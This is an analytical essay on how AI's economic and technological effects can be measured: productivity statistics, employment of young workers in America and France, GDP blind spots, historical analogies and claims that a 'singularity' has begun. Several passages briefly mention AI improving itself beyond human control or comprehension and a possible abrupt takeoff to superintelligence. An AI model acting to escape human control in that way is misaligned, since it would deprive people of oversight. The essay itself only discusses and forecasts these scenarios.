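To benefit from a new technology, companies have to train staff, reorganize work and redesign products, much as factory owners had to rebuild their plants around electric motors. Statisticians count the hours spent on these changes but mostly don't count the resulting better ways of working as output, so measured productivity falls at first. Later the new methods raise output, and measured productivity grows faster than true productivity because the statistics leave out the earlier investment behind the gains.

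In a hypothetical firm with 100 employees and $10 million of annual output, ten employees spend a year redesigning the work around AI instead of making products, and output falls to $9 million. The next year, all 100 return to their old tasks and each produces 15 percent more than before the redesign, so output rises to $11.5 million. Measured productivity falls by 10 percent and then rises by 28 percent. The lasting gain is 15 percent, and part of it is the return on the ten employees' year of work.

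For a whole economy, the distortion is roughly

measured growth = true growth − *i* × (growth of unmeasured investment) + *k* × (growth of the know-how it has built up)

Here *i* is the unmeasured investment as a share of output, and *k* is the share of output that the accumulated know-how earns. Early on, *i* might be 2 percent and growing by 50 percent a year, which lowers measured growth by one percentage point. If *k* is 0.5 percent and the know-how grows by 40 percent a year, that adds back 0.2 points. A decade later, *i* might be 3 percent and growing by 5 percent a year, while *k* has reached 5 percent and the know-how grows by 12 percent a year. Measured growth is then about half a point too high. The early reduction in measured growth occurs because investment is rising, so it fades once companies spend a steady amount on reorganization.

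The theory is hard to disprove with overall productivity statistics, because flat numbers could mean either that the benefits are on their way or that AI isn't very useful to most companies. A better test is to follow individual firms. If the theory is right, firms that spend heavily on reorganizing around AI should at first fall behind similar firms in measured productivity, then overtake them a few years later. According to a chart in Messer's commentary, a 2025 Census Bureau working paper confirms this pattern for early industrial uses of AI. The theory would look weaker if the heavy investors never pulled ahead, or if firms gained just as much without reorganizing.

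Another test is when AI's gains appear in the productivity statistics. Messer expects this to take five to eight years, compared with about fifteen for computers. Counting from ChatGPT's release, that means between late 2027 and late 2030. So far, the national figures show no dip in productivity growth, which has been faster since 2019 than before. AI may be causing the statistics to understate growth, but nobody can observe the true rate directly.

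### Fewer first jobs in America

Changes that affect one group of workers can be hidden in national totals. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, looked for such changes in records from ADP, a payroll company. They followed the same firms, which together had 3.5 to 5 million employees in any month, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five equal groups by how much of the work a language model could do or speed up.

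The study found no widespread loss of jobs. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment grew by about 6 percent in the whole sample and by 4 percent in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and rose by 10 percent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

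The shortfall reached 15 percent in July 2025, after growing by almost half a percentage point a month for about 32 months. Over the next 11 months, it grew by about 0.4 points a month. It is still growing, but it shows no sign of accelerating as AI's abilities have.

Even if AI caused the entire shortfall, it would have affected at most about 1.2 percent of all jobs in the sample. The share is small because workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and 57 percent of them were in the two most exposed groups in 2022.

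Iscenko and Millet (2026) dispute that AI is the cause and instead blame the sharp rise in interest rates that began in 2022, which hit some occupations harder than others. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this and other explanations by comparing occupations that were alike in one respect, such as sensitivity to interest rates, but differed in exposure to AI. The table shows how far employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind that in the least exposed fifth. These estimates come from a smaller sample, limited to firms with records since 2018. The true value usually lies within two standard errors of the estimate.

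| Occupations made comparable by | Gap in percentage points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | 4.1 |
| Amount of remote work | −15.2 | 4.6 |
| Share of college graduates | −9.1 | 5.3 |
| All three | −8.0 | 5.7 |

Adjusting for interest rates hardly changes the result, and the gap kept widening long after rates peaked. Adjusting for education halves the gap and leaves the estimate too uncertain to rule out zero. The market for young graduates may have weakened for reasons unrelated to AI. Alternatively, AI may be best at the written-down knowledge colleges teach, in which case adjusting for education removes part of the effect the study is meant to measure. A similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree gives some support to the second explanation.

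The study also used records of conversations with Anthropic's Claude to distinguish occupations where people mostly delegate tasks to AI from those where they mostly work with it. Employment of young workers fell where delegation was common, but it was flat or rising in occupations with more cooperative use, where workers over 40 also gained. Interest rates alone would not obviously produce this pattern.

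Employment in more and less exposed occupations had sometimes diverged before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, though the gap had returned to about its earlier level by November 2022. ADP's sample also overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations, and national surveys show a smaller divergence. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) add in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that estimates adjusted for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to the choice of method. They describe their results as early indicators, not a measurement of AI's effect.

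### Fewer hires and fewer departures in France

The American gap comes from reduced hiring, not from more people leaving or losing their jobs. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found the same in France in *Generative AI*, an October 2026 study for the Banque de France. They combined records of hiring and departures from January 2019 to March 2026 with the central bank's survey of how firms use AI. A language model rated how well AI could do each occupation's tasks, taking into account the need for expertise, physical presence and human contact. The study covers more than 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent* (2026).

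Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* gives the main results for people aged 21 to 29 with permanent contracts.

| Change since November 2022 | Most exposed occupations | Least exposed |
|---|---|---|
| New permanent contracts | −28% | −7.5% |
| Permanent contracts ending | −23% | −6% |

In the most exposed occupations, this comes to about 75,000 fewer permanent hires of young people a year. But departures fell almost as much. An occupation that once had 100 hires and 100 departures a year would now have 72 hires and 77 departures. It would lose 5 jobs a year, rather than the 28 it would have lost if departures had not fallen. Firms that use AI intensively do not differ significantly from others in total employment.

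When employers hire less, workers have fewer jobs to move to, so fewer of them leave, and employers then have fewer vacancies to fill. AI may have started this cycle in occupations exposed to AI, but a weak economy could also have started it. Either way, it hurts people looking for a first job more than people who already have one.

A general slowdown probably explains part of the decline, since permanent hiring of young people fell by 7.5 percent even in the occupations least exposed to AI. The French Treasury's review *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) concludes that research can't yet determine AI's total effect on employment, because too little time has passed and firms have adopted AI only modestly.

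### Time saved and work finished

Time saved at work doesn't always increase output. Suppose AI saves a scientist eight hours in a 40-hour week by speeding up reading, coding and writing. That leaves time for a quarter more of the same work. But if the scientist spends those hours on new hypotheses and the laboratory is already fully booked, the extra hypotheses go untested and the number of confirmed discoveries doesn't rise. The extra hypotheses could still help if they let the laboratory choose better experiments.

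Surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them can therefore overstate its effect on output even if the answers are accurate. The answers may also be inaccurate. The programmers in METR's trial thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

### What output statistics miss

GDP counts what people pay for, so it misses most of the value of free services. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that by early 2026 generative AI was worth $172 billion a year to American consumers beyond what they paid for it, up from $112 billion one year earlier. Free AI can also lower GDP. If someone gets a usable answer from a chatbot instead of paying a lawyer $300, they may be better off, but measured output falls by $300.

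These amounts are too small to hide a transformation. The $60 billion increase is about 0.2 percent of American GDP, so including it would have raised one year's growth by about 0.2 percentage points. Counting this kind of benefit only for AI would also be inconsistent, because people value clean water and antibiotics at far more than they cost, and GDP leaves out that difference too.

Economic statistics can also miss improvements in quality. To calculate real output, statisticians divide spending by a price index. If a subscription still costs $20 a month but its AI can do twice as much, the real price has halved and real output has doubled. Unless the index reflects the improvement, the statistics show no change. This adjustment is especially difficult for AI because there is no agreed definition of "twice as much" when a model goes from drafting emails to writing software.

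The error matters less when businesses are the customers. GDP counts only final products, so a law firm's AI subscription is counted through the services the firm sells. The price index for legal services should reflect any savings the firm passes on as lower prices, but it will probably not capture the gain if the firm delivers better contracts at the old price. Statisticians have long had trouble measuring quality in law, medicine and education, so AI could improve these services considerably without raising measured output much.

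## Can people living through a transformation tell how fast it is going?

The leading economists of the industrial revolution didn't know they were living through it. In *Energy and the English Industrial Revolution* (2010), the historian E. A. Wrigley writes that an ordinary English person in the 1790s would have known all about the revolution in France but been astonished to hear of one at home. Adam Smith, Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo argued that such a transformation could not happen. People today have far better statistics, but they face some of the same difficulties.

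### Why Smith and Ricardo expected growth to stop

The classical economists expected growth to stop because production needs land as well as labor and capital, and the supply of land is fixed. Nearly everything came from the land, including the charcoal for smelting iron, so a growing economy had to farm poorer land or work its good land harder. Either way, each extra worker would add less, and wages and profits would fall until growth ended. Ricardo wrote in 1817, when cotton mills had been spreading for decades, that this outcome would be "rendered permanent by the laws of nature".

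Scholars dispute how much weight Ricardo gave this as a forecast, according to *The Classical Theory of Economic Growth*. The theory also served as an argument against the corn laws, which restricted grain imports. But the forecast was sensible at the time. Wrigley holds that the classical economists described exactly what had happened in earlier periods of industrial advance, according to *Britons who saw coal fuel nation's rise and rise*, a Times Higher Education review of his book. He thinks that until almost the middle of the nineteenth century, people could reasonably fear that England would stagnate as Holland had.

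The economists overlooked coal, which provides energy without taking up farmland or forest. Coal already supplied half the energy used in England and Wales in the first decade of the eighteenth century, some seventy years before Smith published *The Wealth of Nations*. At first it supplied only heat. Steam engines later turned that heat into motion, and the limit Ricardo considered permanent gradually disappeared. Wrigley therefore thinks historians should ask less about why growth sped up and more about why it didn't stop. Many people marveled at the new mills and engines, but even an accurate measure of growth in 1800 would not have shown whether it would last.

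The industrial revolution was named late. The French economist Adolphe Blanqui wrote of an industrial revolution in 1837 and Friedrich Engels did so in 1845, but the phrase became common in English only after Arnold Toynbee's lectures on the subject appeared in 1884, about a century after the first cotton mills. Modern statistics might have shortened the delay, but not by much. If growth fluctuated as much then as it does now, the half-point rise in growth that Crafts estimated for Britain around 1801 would have taken 36 years to detect, as long as it would take to detect the half-point rise Cowen expects from AI.

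### One economy, three different trends

Wrigley's energy figures, in an article for the economics site VoxEU, show how much the apparent pace of change depends on the choice of data. Coal use *per person* in England and Wales doubled roughly every fifty years for three centuries, without any obvious break. *Total* use followed a quite different pattern, which the table shows as doubling times.

| Period | Years for total coal use to double | Years for total energy use to double |
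|---|---|---|
| 1600s to 1650s | 35 | 86 |
| 1650s to 1700s | 45 | 94 |
| 1700s to 1750s | 67 | 111 |
| 1750s to 1800s | 33 | 43 |
| 1800s to 1850s | 24 | 27 |

Total energy use accelerated most because coal supplied only 11 percent of it in the 1560s, so even fast growth in coal use raised the total only slightly. By the 1850s coal supplied 92 percent, and total energy use grew almost as fast as coal use. Population growth explains much of the difference between total coal use and coal use per person.

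Someone in the 1750s with perfect coal statistics would have seen that growth had been slowing for a century, just before it sped up. The per-person figures would have shown a steady trend. None of these series is wrong, but they imply different start dates for the energy revolution.

### Two curves that look alike

Even when people agree on what to measure, early data rarely show the shape of a curve. Suppose a quantity follows the hyperbola 5/(5 − *t*), which reaches infinity in year 5. An observer who doesn't know this draws an exponential curve through the values for years 0 and 2.

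| Year | Hyperbola | Exponential | Hyperbola relative to exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | equal |
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.29 | 3% lower |
| 2 | 1.67 | 1.67 | equal |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.15 | 16% higher |
| 4 | 5 | 2.78 | 80% higher |

If each measurement can be off by 10 percent, the curves are indistinguishable through year 3, when a reading of 2.3 would still fit both. The ranges separate only after about 3.2 years, 1.8 years before the faster curve reaches infinity. If the error were only 2 percent, they would separate after about 2.4 years, so measurements five times as accurate would give less than one extra year of warning.

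The observer can also keep adjusting the exponential. An exponential that starts at 0.95 and grows 36 percent a year stays within about 5 percent of the hyperbola through year 3. In year 4, no exponential fits all five values to within 10 percent, but by then the quantity is doubling within a year. Estimates of world output in ancient times have errors far larger than 10 percent.

S-curves cause the same trouble in the other direction. On the simplest S-curve, a quantity *x* with a ceiling *K* grows at the rate

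*r* × (1 − *x*/*K*)

When a logistic S-curve has reached a tenth of its ceiling, its growth rate is only 10 percent below the initial rate *r*. A small error in measuring the growth rate can therefore hide the ceiling. Fisher and Severini describe a long dispute of this kind between Kurzweil and Theodore Modis, a researcher who has fitted S-curves to many trends. Modis thinks Kurzweil mistakes the middle of an S-curve for an exponential. Kurzweil replies that they disagree only about how long the curves take to level off. Modis's own record shows how hard it is to find a ceiling. In 2005 he expected internet use to level off at around 72 percent of people, but in the United States it has passed 90 percent.

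### How the analyst's choices change the pace

A claim that progress is "twice as fast" depends on the baseline period. Suppose the best score on some test rises by 10 points in the first year, 2 in the second, 2 in the third and 12 in the fourth. The fourth year is 6 times as fast as the third, 2.6 times as fast as the average of the first three, and 1.2 times as fast as the first. If a delayed project caused the two slow years, the fourth year's gain may include that project's results. The sevenfold acceleration in OpenAI's pretraining loss has this weakness, and METR's estimate for Anthropic has it to a lesser degree.

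In an October speech to the International Monetary Fund, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the company's researchers now produce almost ten times as much code as they did in its first four years (Clark 2026, *Import AI 477*). Anthropic's figures for code merged per engineer rose only 1.4-fold between the first and second quarters of 2026. Both figures can be right, since the first covers years of change and the second covers three months.

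An analyst can also find a break in a smooth curve that has none. Suppose they describe the hyperbola's first four years with two growth rates, one before a chosen date and one after it. The second rate is 2.1 times the first if the break is at year 1, 2.2 times if it is at year 2, and 2.3 times if it is at year 3. The analyst would report that growth roughly doubled on whichever date they chose, although it was speeding up all along. Two straight lines may still predict the next six months better than a curve, as Epoch AI found for several measures of AI, but a good fit doesn't show that anything special happened at the break.

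The choice of scale can make an acceleration disappear. Suppose the number of jobs a machine finishes per hour rises along a hyperbola. The time it takes per job then falls in a straight line, for example from 60 minutes at one job per hour to 12 minutes at five.

| Measure of progress | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 4 relative to year 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra jobs per hour | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.83 | 2.5 | 10 times |
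| Growth in jobs per hour | 25% | 33% | 50% | 100% | 4 times |
| Minutes saved per job | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | no change |

A customer waiting for one job would see steady progress, while a factory owner would see explosive growth, because each uses the scale that suits their purpose. Analysts who compare AI's current pace with its past pace should therefore say which scale they used and why it matters for the effect they care about.

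### Getting used to it

Personal impressions are a poor way to measure the pace of change. In June 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, argued in *The Gentle Singularity* that takeoff had begun and that living through it would feel manageable. In his account, people first marvel that AI can write a good paragraph and soon wonder when it will write a good novel. He adds that progress always looks "vertical looking forward and flat going backwards".

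Every point on an exponential curve can feel like the foot of a cliff. If a quantity doubles each year, it will be 32 times as large in five years and was a thirty-second of its present size five years ago. This holds in any year, so the feeling is no evidence that the present is special. If the doubling time is shrinking, the growth rate is rising, but people would need careful measurements to notice.

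People who compare each year only with the one before will notice how fast things are changing but lose track of how much has changed overall. Someone who tries AI once and returns two years later sees two years of progress at once, and can easily make the opposite mistake of taking it for a sudden jump.

In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Mowshowitz criticizes Altman's essay for trying to convince readers that everything will be fine when, by default, it won't be. The criticism is fair as it applies to adaptation, because people's ability to get used to almost anything is little evidence of whether the change is slow enough to control.

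### What people mean by "the singularity"

By late 2026 several executives had declared that a singularity was under way. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026), a survey of such claims for *Fortune*, quotes Elon Musk as saying in January that "we have entered the singularity", while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind speaks only of its "foothills". The payments company Stripe gave an exact starting date in a letter to investors obtained by Primack and Lawler (2026, *Stripe says "the singularity" has begun*). *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (ABC News, 2026) and *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) report Altman's statements.

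| Who | When | Claim | Meaning given to the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | July 2026 | "We're now, like, in the singularity" | AI can improve itself, bringing rapid progress that may be hard to control (ABC News' description) |
| Stripe | August 2026 | it began on January 1, 2026 | a major turning point in long-term trends |
| Clark | October 2026 | it began this year | science and technology advance so fast that people struggle to keep up |
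| Altman | December 2026 | "on the eve of the singularity" | AI advances beyond human control and comprehension (Sanders's description) |

Altman went from saying we were "in" the singularity to saying we were "on the eve of" it in just over four months, while AI became more capable. He may have come to mean something stronger by "singularity", or he may use the word loosely. Fisher and Severini count at least nine overlapping theories of what a singularity is. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who popularized the term, described a point where "our models must be discarded", and Kurzweil added the merging of people with machines. Each claim in the table could be true without either of these happening.

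Stripe's claim is the easiest to check because it concerns the company's own figures. Kahn reports that new sign-ups rose 50 percent in a year and that incorporations through Stripe's service for new companies more than doubled. Census data show a 20 percent rise in one-person firms since 2025, with little change in the number of larger new firms. That is a real change in who starts businesses, but much smaller than the one Stripe saw, so part of Stripe's growth probably came from gaining market share. A turning point on a certain date also fits poorly with Altman's picture of "one smooth curve", which has no such point.

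Clark's definition arguably already fits mathematics. Kahn notes that mathematicians may need months or years to work through the 722 papers that OpenAI posted in October. Clark's examples from other fields, such as drug candidates and remotely operated laboratory equipment, show what AI can do but not that those fields as a whole have sped up. Clark expects them to speed up in the coming years. Someone can therefore accept that a singularity in Clark's sense has begun and still expect growth figures to stay ordinary for some time.

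Altman's version would be harder to refute with economic data. In December he predicted that AI would make society much richer but that "GDP may go down", because AI makes things cheaper. Falling prices can reduce GDP measured in dollars, but real GDP adjusts for price changes and would miss only the gains from free services and unmeasured quality. Anyone who holds this view should name other evidence that would count against it, such as no improvement in health or living costs by a stated year.

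### Is the dispute about history or about facts?

Fisher and Severini think that people who disagree about whether AI will transform society disagree mainly about how history and technology work, and less about AI itself. They divide the debate into "transformationalists" and "skeptics". Strong transformationalists consider radical change inevitable, while weak ones consider it likely. Weak skeptics think others are forecasting from the wrong curve, and strong ones doubt that anyone can usefully forecast technology over the long term.

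They trace these positions to three questions that, in their view, science cannot settle: whether a machine can be intelligent and how anyone would know, how long a stretch of history forecasters should use, and whether innovations will outpace bottlenecks. Genewein (2026), in *What comes after AGI?*, is more optimistic about evidence and sees the subject moving from philosophical speculation to empirical research. Data could go much further toward settling some of the three questions than others.

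No experiment will convince someone who defines intelligence as biological that a machine is intelligent, but that definition doesn't affect how fast AI changes the world. We can measure what machines can do. For example, the economist Daron Acemoglu argued that AI trained on human behavior would not surpass people at work where nobody can say clearly what a good outcome is. AI's mathematical discoveries don't refute this, because a computer can check whether a proof is correct. A few years of results from management or design would test his claim much better.

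Data are less help in deciding which stretch of history to use. Acemoglu deliberately forecasts no more than ten years ahead, while Kurzweil's trend begins with the Big Bang. Forecasters can withhold recent data from their models and check which span of history predicts it best. But success at predicting the past was no guide for Ricardo, and it will be no guide now if AI breaks a pattern that has held for all of history.

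The question about bottlenecks is more empirical than Fisher and Severini suggest. They cite a finding by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that research productivity may be halving about every 13 years, and contrast it with the doubling that transformationalists would expect. But progress can accelerate even as ideas get harder to find, as in the software feedback loop when *r* is above 1. The two sides therefore disagree about how quickly AI can supply research effort and how much of the work it can do, both of which can be measured.

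The 2026 economic survey gives Fisher and Severini some support, since economists and AI experts disagreed more about growth than about AI's abilities. But people who start from different views of history can still learn from the same evidence. Suppose one person gives an abrupt takeoff a 5 percent chance and another gives it 50 percent. Both then observe something five times as likely if the abrupt view is right as if it is wrong. Their estimates should rise to 21 and 83 percent after one such observation, and to 87 and 99 percent after three independent ones.

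No amount of data would settle some disagreements. People will still dispute how much change counts as "transformative", and whether a rapid change was a break from the past or part of a longer trend. Historians still have no consensus on the definition, origins or dates of the industrial revolution. Forecasts also influence the outcome. Fisher and Severini point out that companies and states that believe AGI is inevitable will race to build it first, which makes it more likely. Governments could also slow AI development. Altman said in December that limits will be needed on how fast and how far AI improves itself. Such limits would delay an abrupt takeoff, but the delay would not mean that people who expected slow change had been right.

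### Observations that would separate the views

Evidence helps only where the views predict different things. More solved mathematical problems, higher benchmark scores and more chatbot users are consistent with all of them, so news of these should change few minds. Economic growth is also less informative than it seems. Growth of 2 percent in 2028 would be evidence against fast but continuous change. It would hardly help distinguish the abrupt view from the slow one, because on the abrupt view the economy may look ordinary until shortly before everything changes.

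In Anthropic's economic scenarios, American GDP in 2030 is $34.1 trillion, $36.3 trillion or $44.4 trillion in 2025 prices, compared with $33.5 trillion without any extra effect of AI, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic宣布奇点已至！SI或把美国GDP推上44万亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report. If output in 2026 is still on the baseline path, GDP would have to grow about 2.5, 4 or 9 percent a year from 2027 to 2030 to reach these totals.

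Medical evidence will take longer. In September 2026, Insilico Medicine gave a drug designed with generative AI to the first patient in a 52-week trial, so the trial can't finish before late 2027, however capable AI becomes.

In the table below, the abrupt view is that AI will go from automating its own research to superintelligence within about a year. The fast but continuous view is that there will be several years of visible acceleration, and the slow view is that change will be gradual over decades. The thresholds and dates are rough, and they test only versions of the two faster views in which takeoff starts before 2030. Someone who expects an abrupt takeoff in 2040 would make much the same predictions for the years before it as someone who holds the slow view.

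| Observation | Abrupt | Fast but continuous | Slow | Visible by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents' success on research tasks that take people two to four hours (46% in October 2026) | above 90% | about 70% | no firm prediction, since abilities may outrun their use | mid-2027 |
| Pace of AI progress at a leading company, relative to its pace before AI helped much | above 5 times and still rising | 2 to 4 times | below 2 times, or faster with little effect elsewhere | end of 2027 |
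| Shortfall in young Americans' employment in exposed occupations (19% in June 2026) | little warning before AI research is fully automated | well above 30%, with older workers also affected | about 30% if the present trend continues, or less | end of 2028 |
| American economic growth, 2027–2029 | ordinary until shortly before a jump | about 4% a year and rising | 2 to 3% a year | early 2030 |
| New drugs entering human trials each year | a sudden flood once AI surpasses human researchers | several times the 2026 number | less than twice the 2026 number | 2030 |
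| Growth of world electricity generation | a jump after robots begin to build power plants | above 10% a year | below 5% a year | early 2030s |
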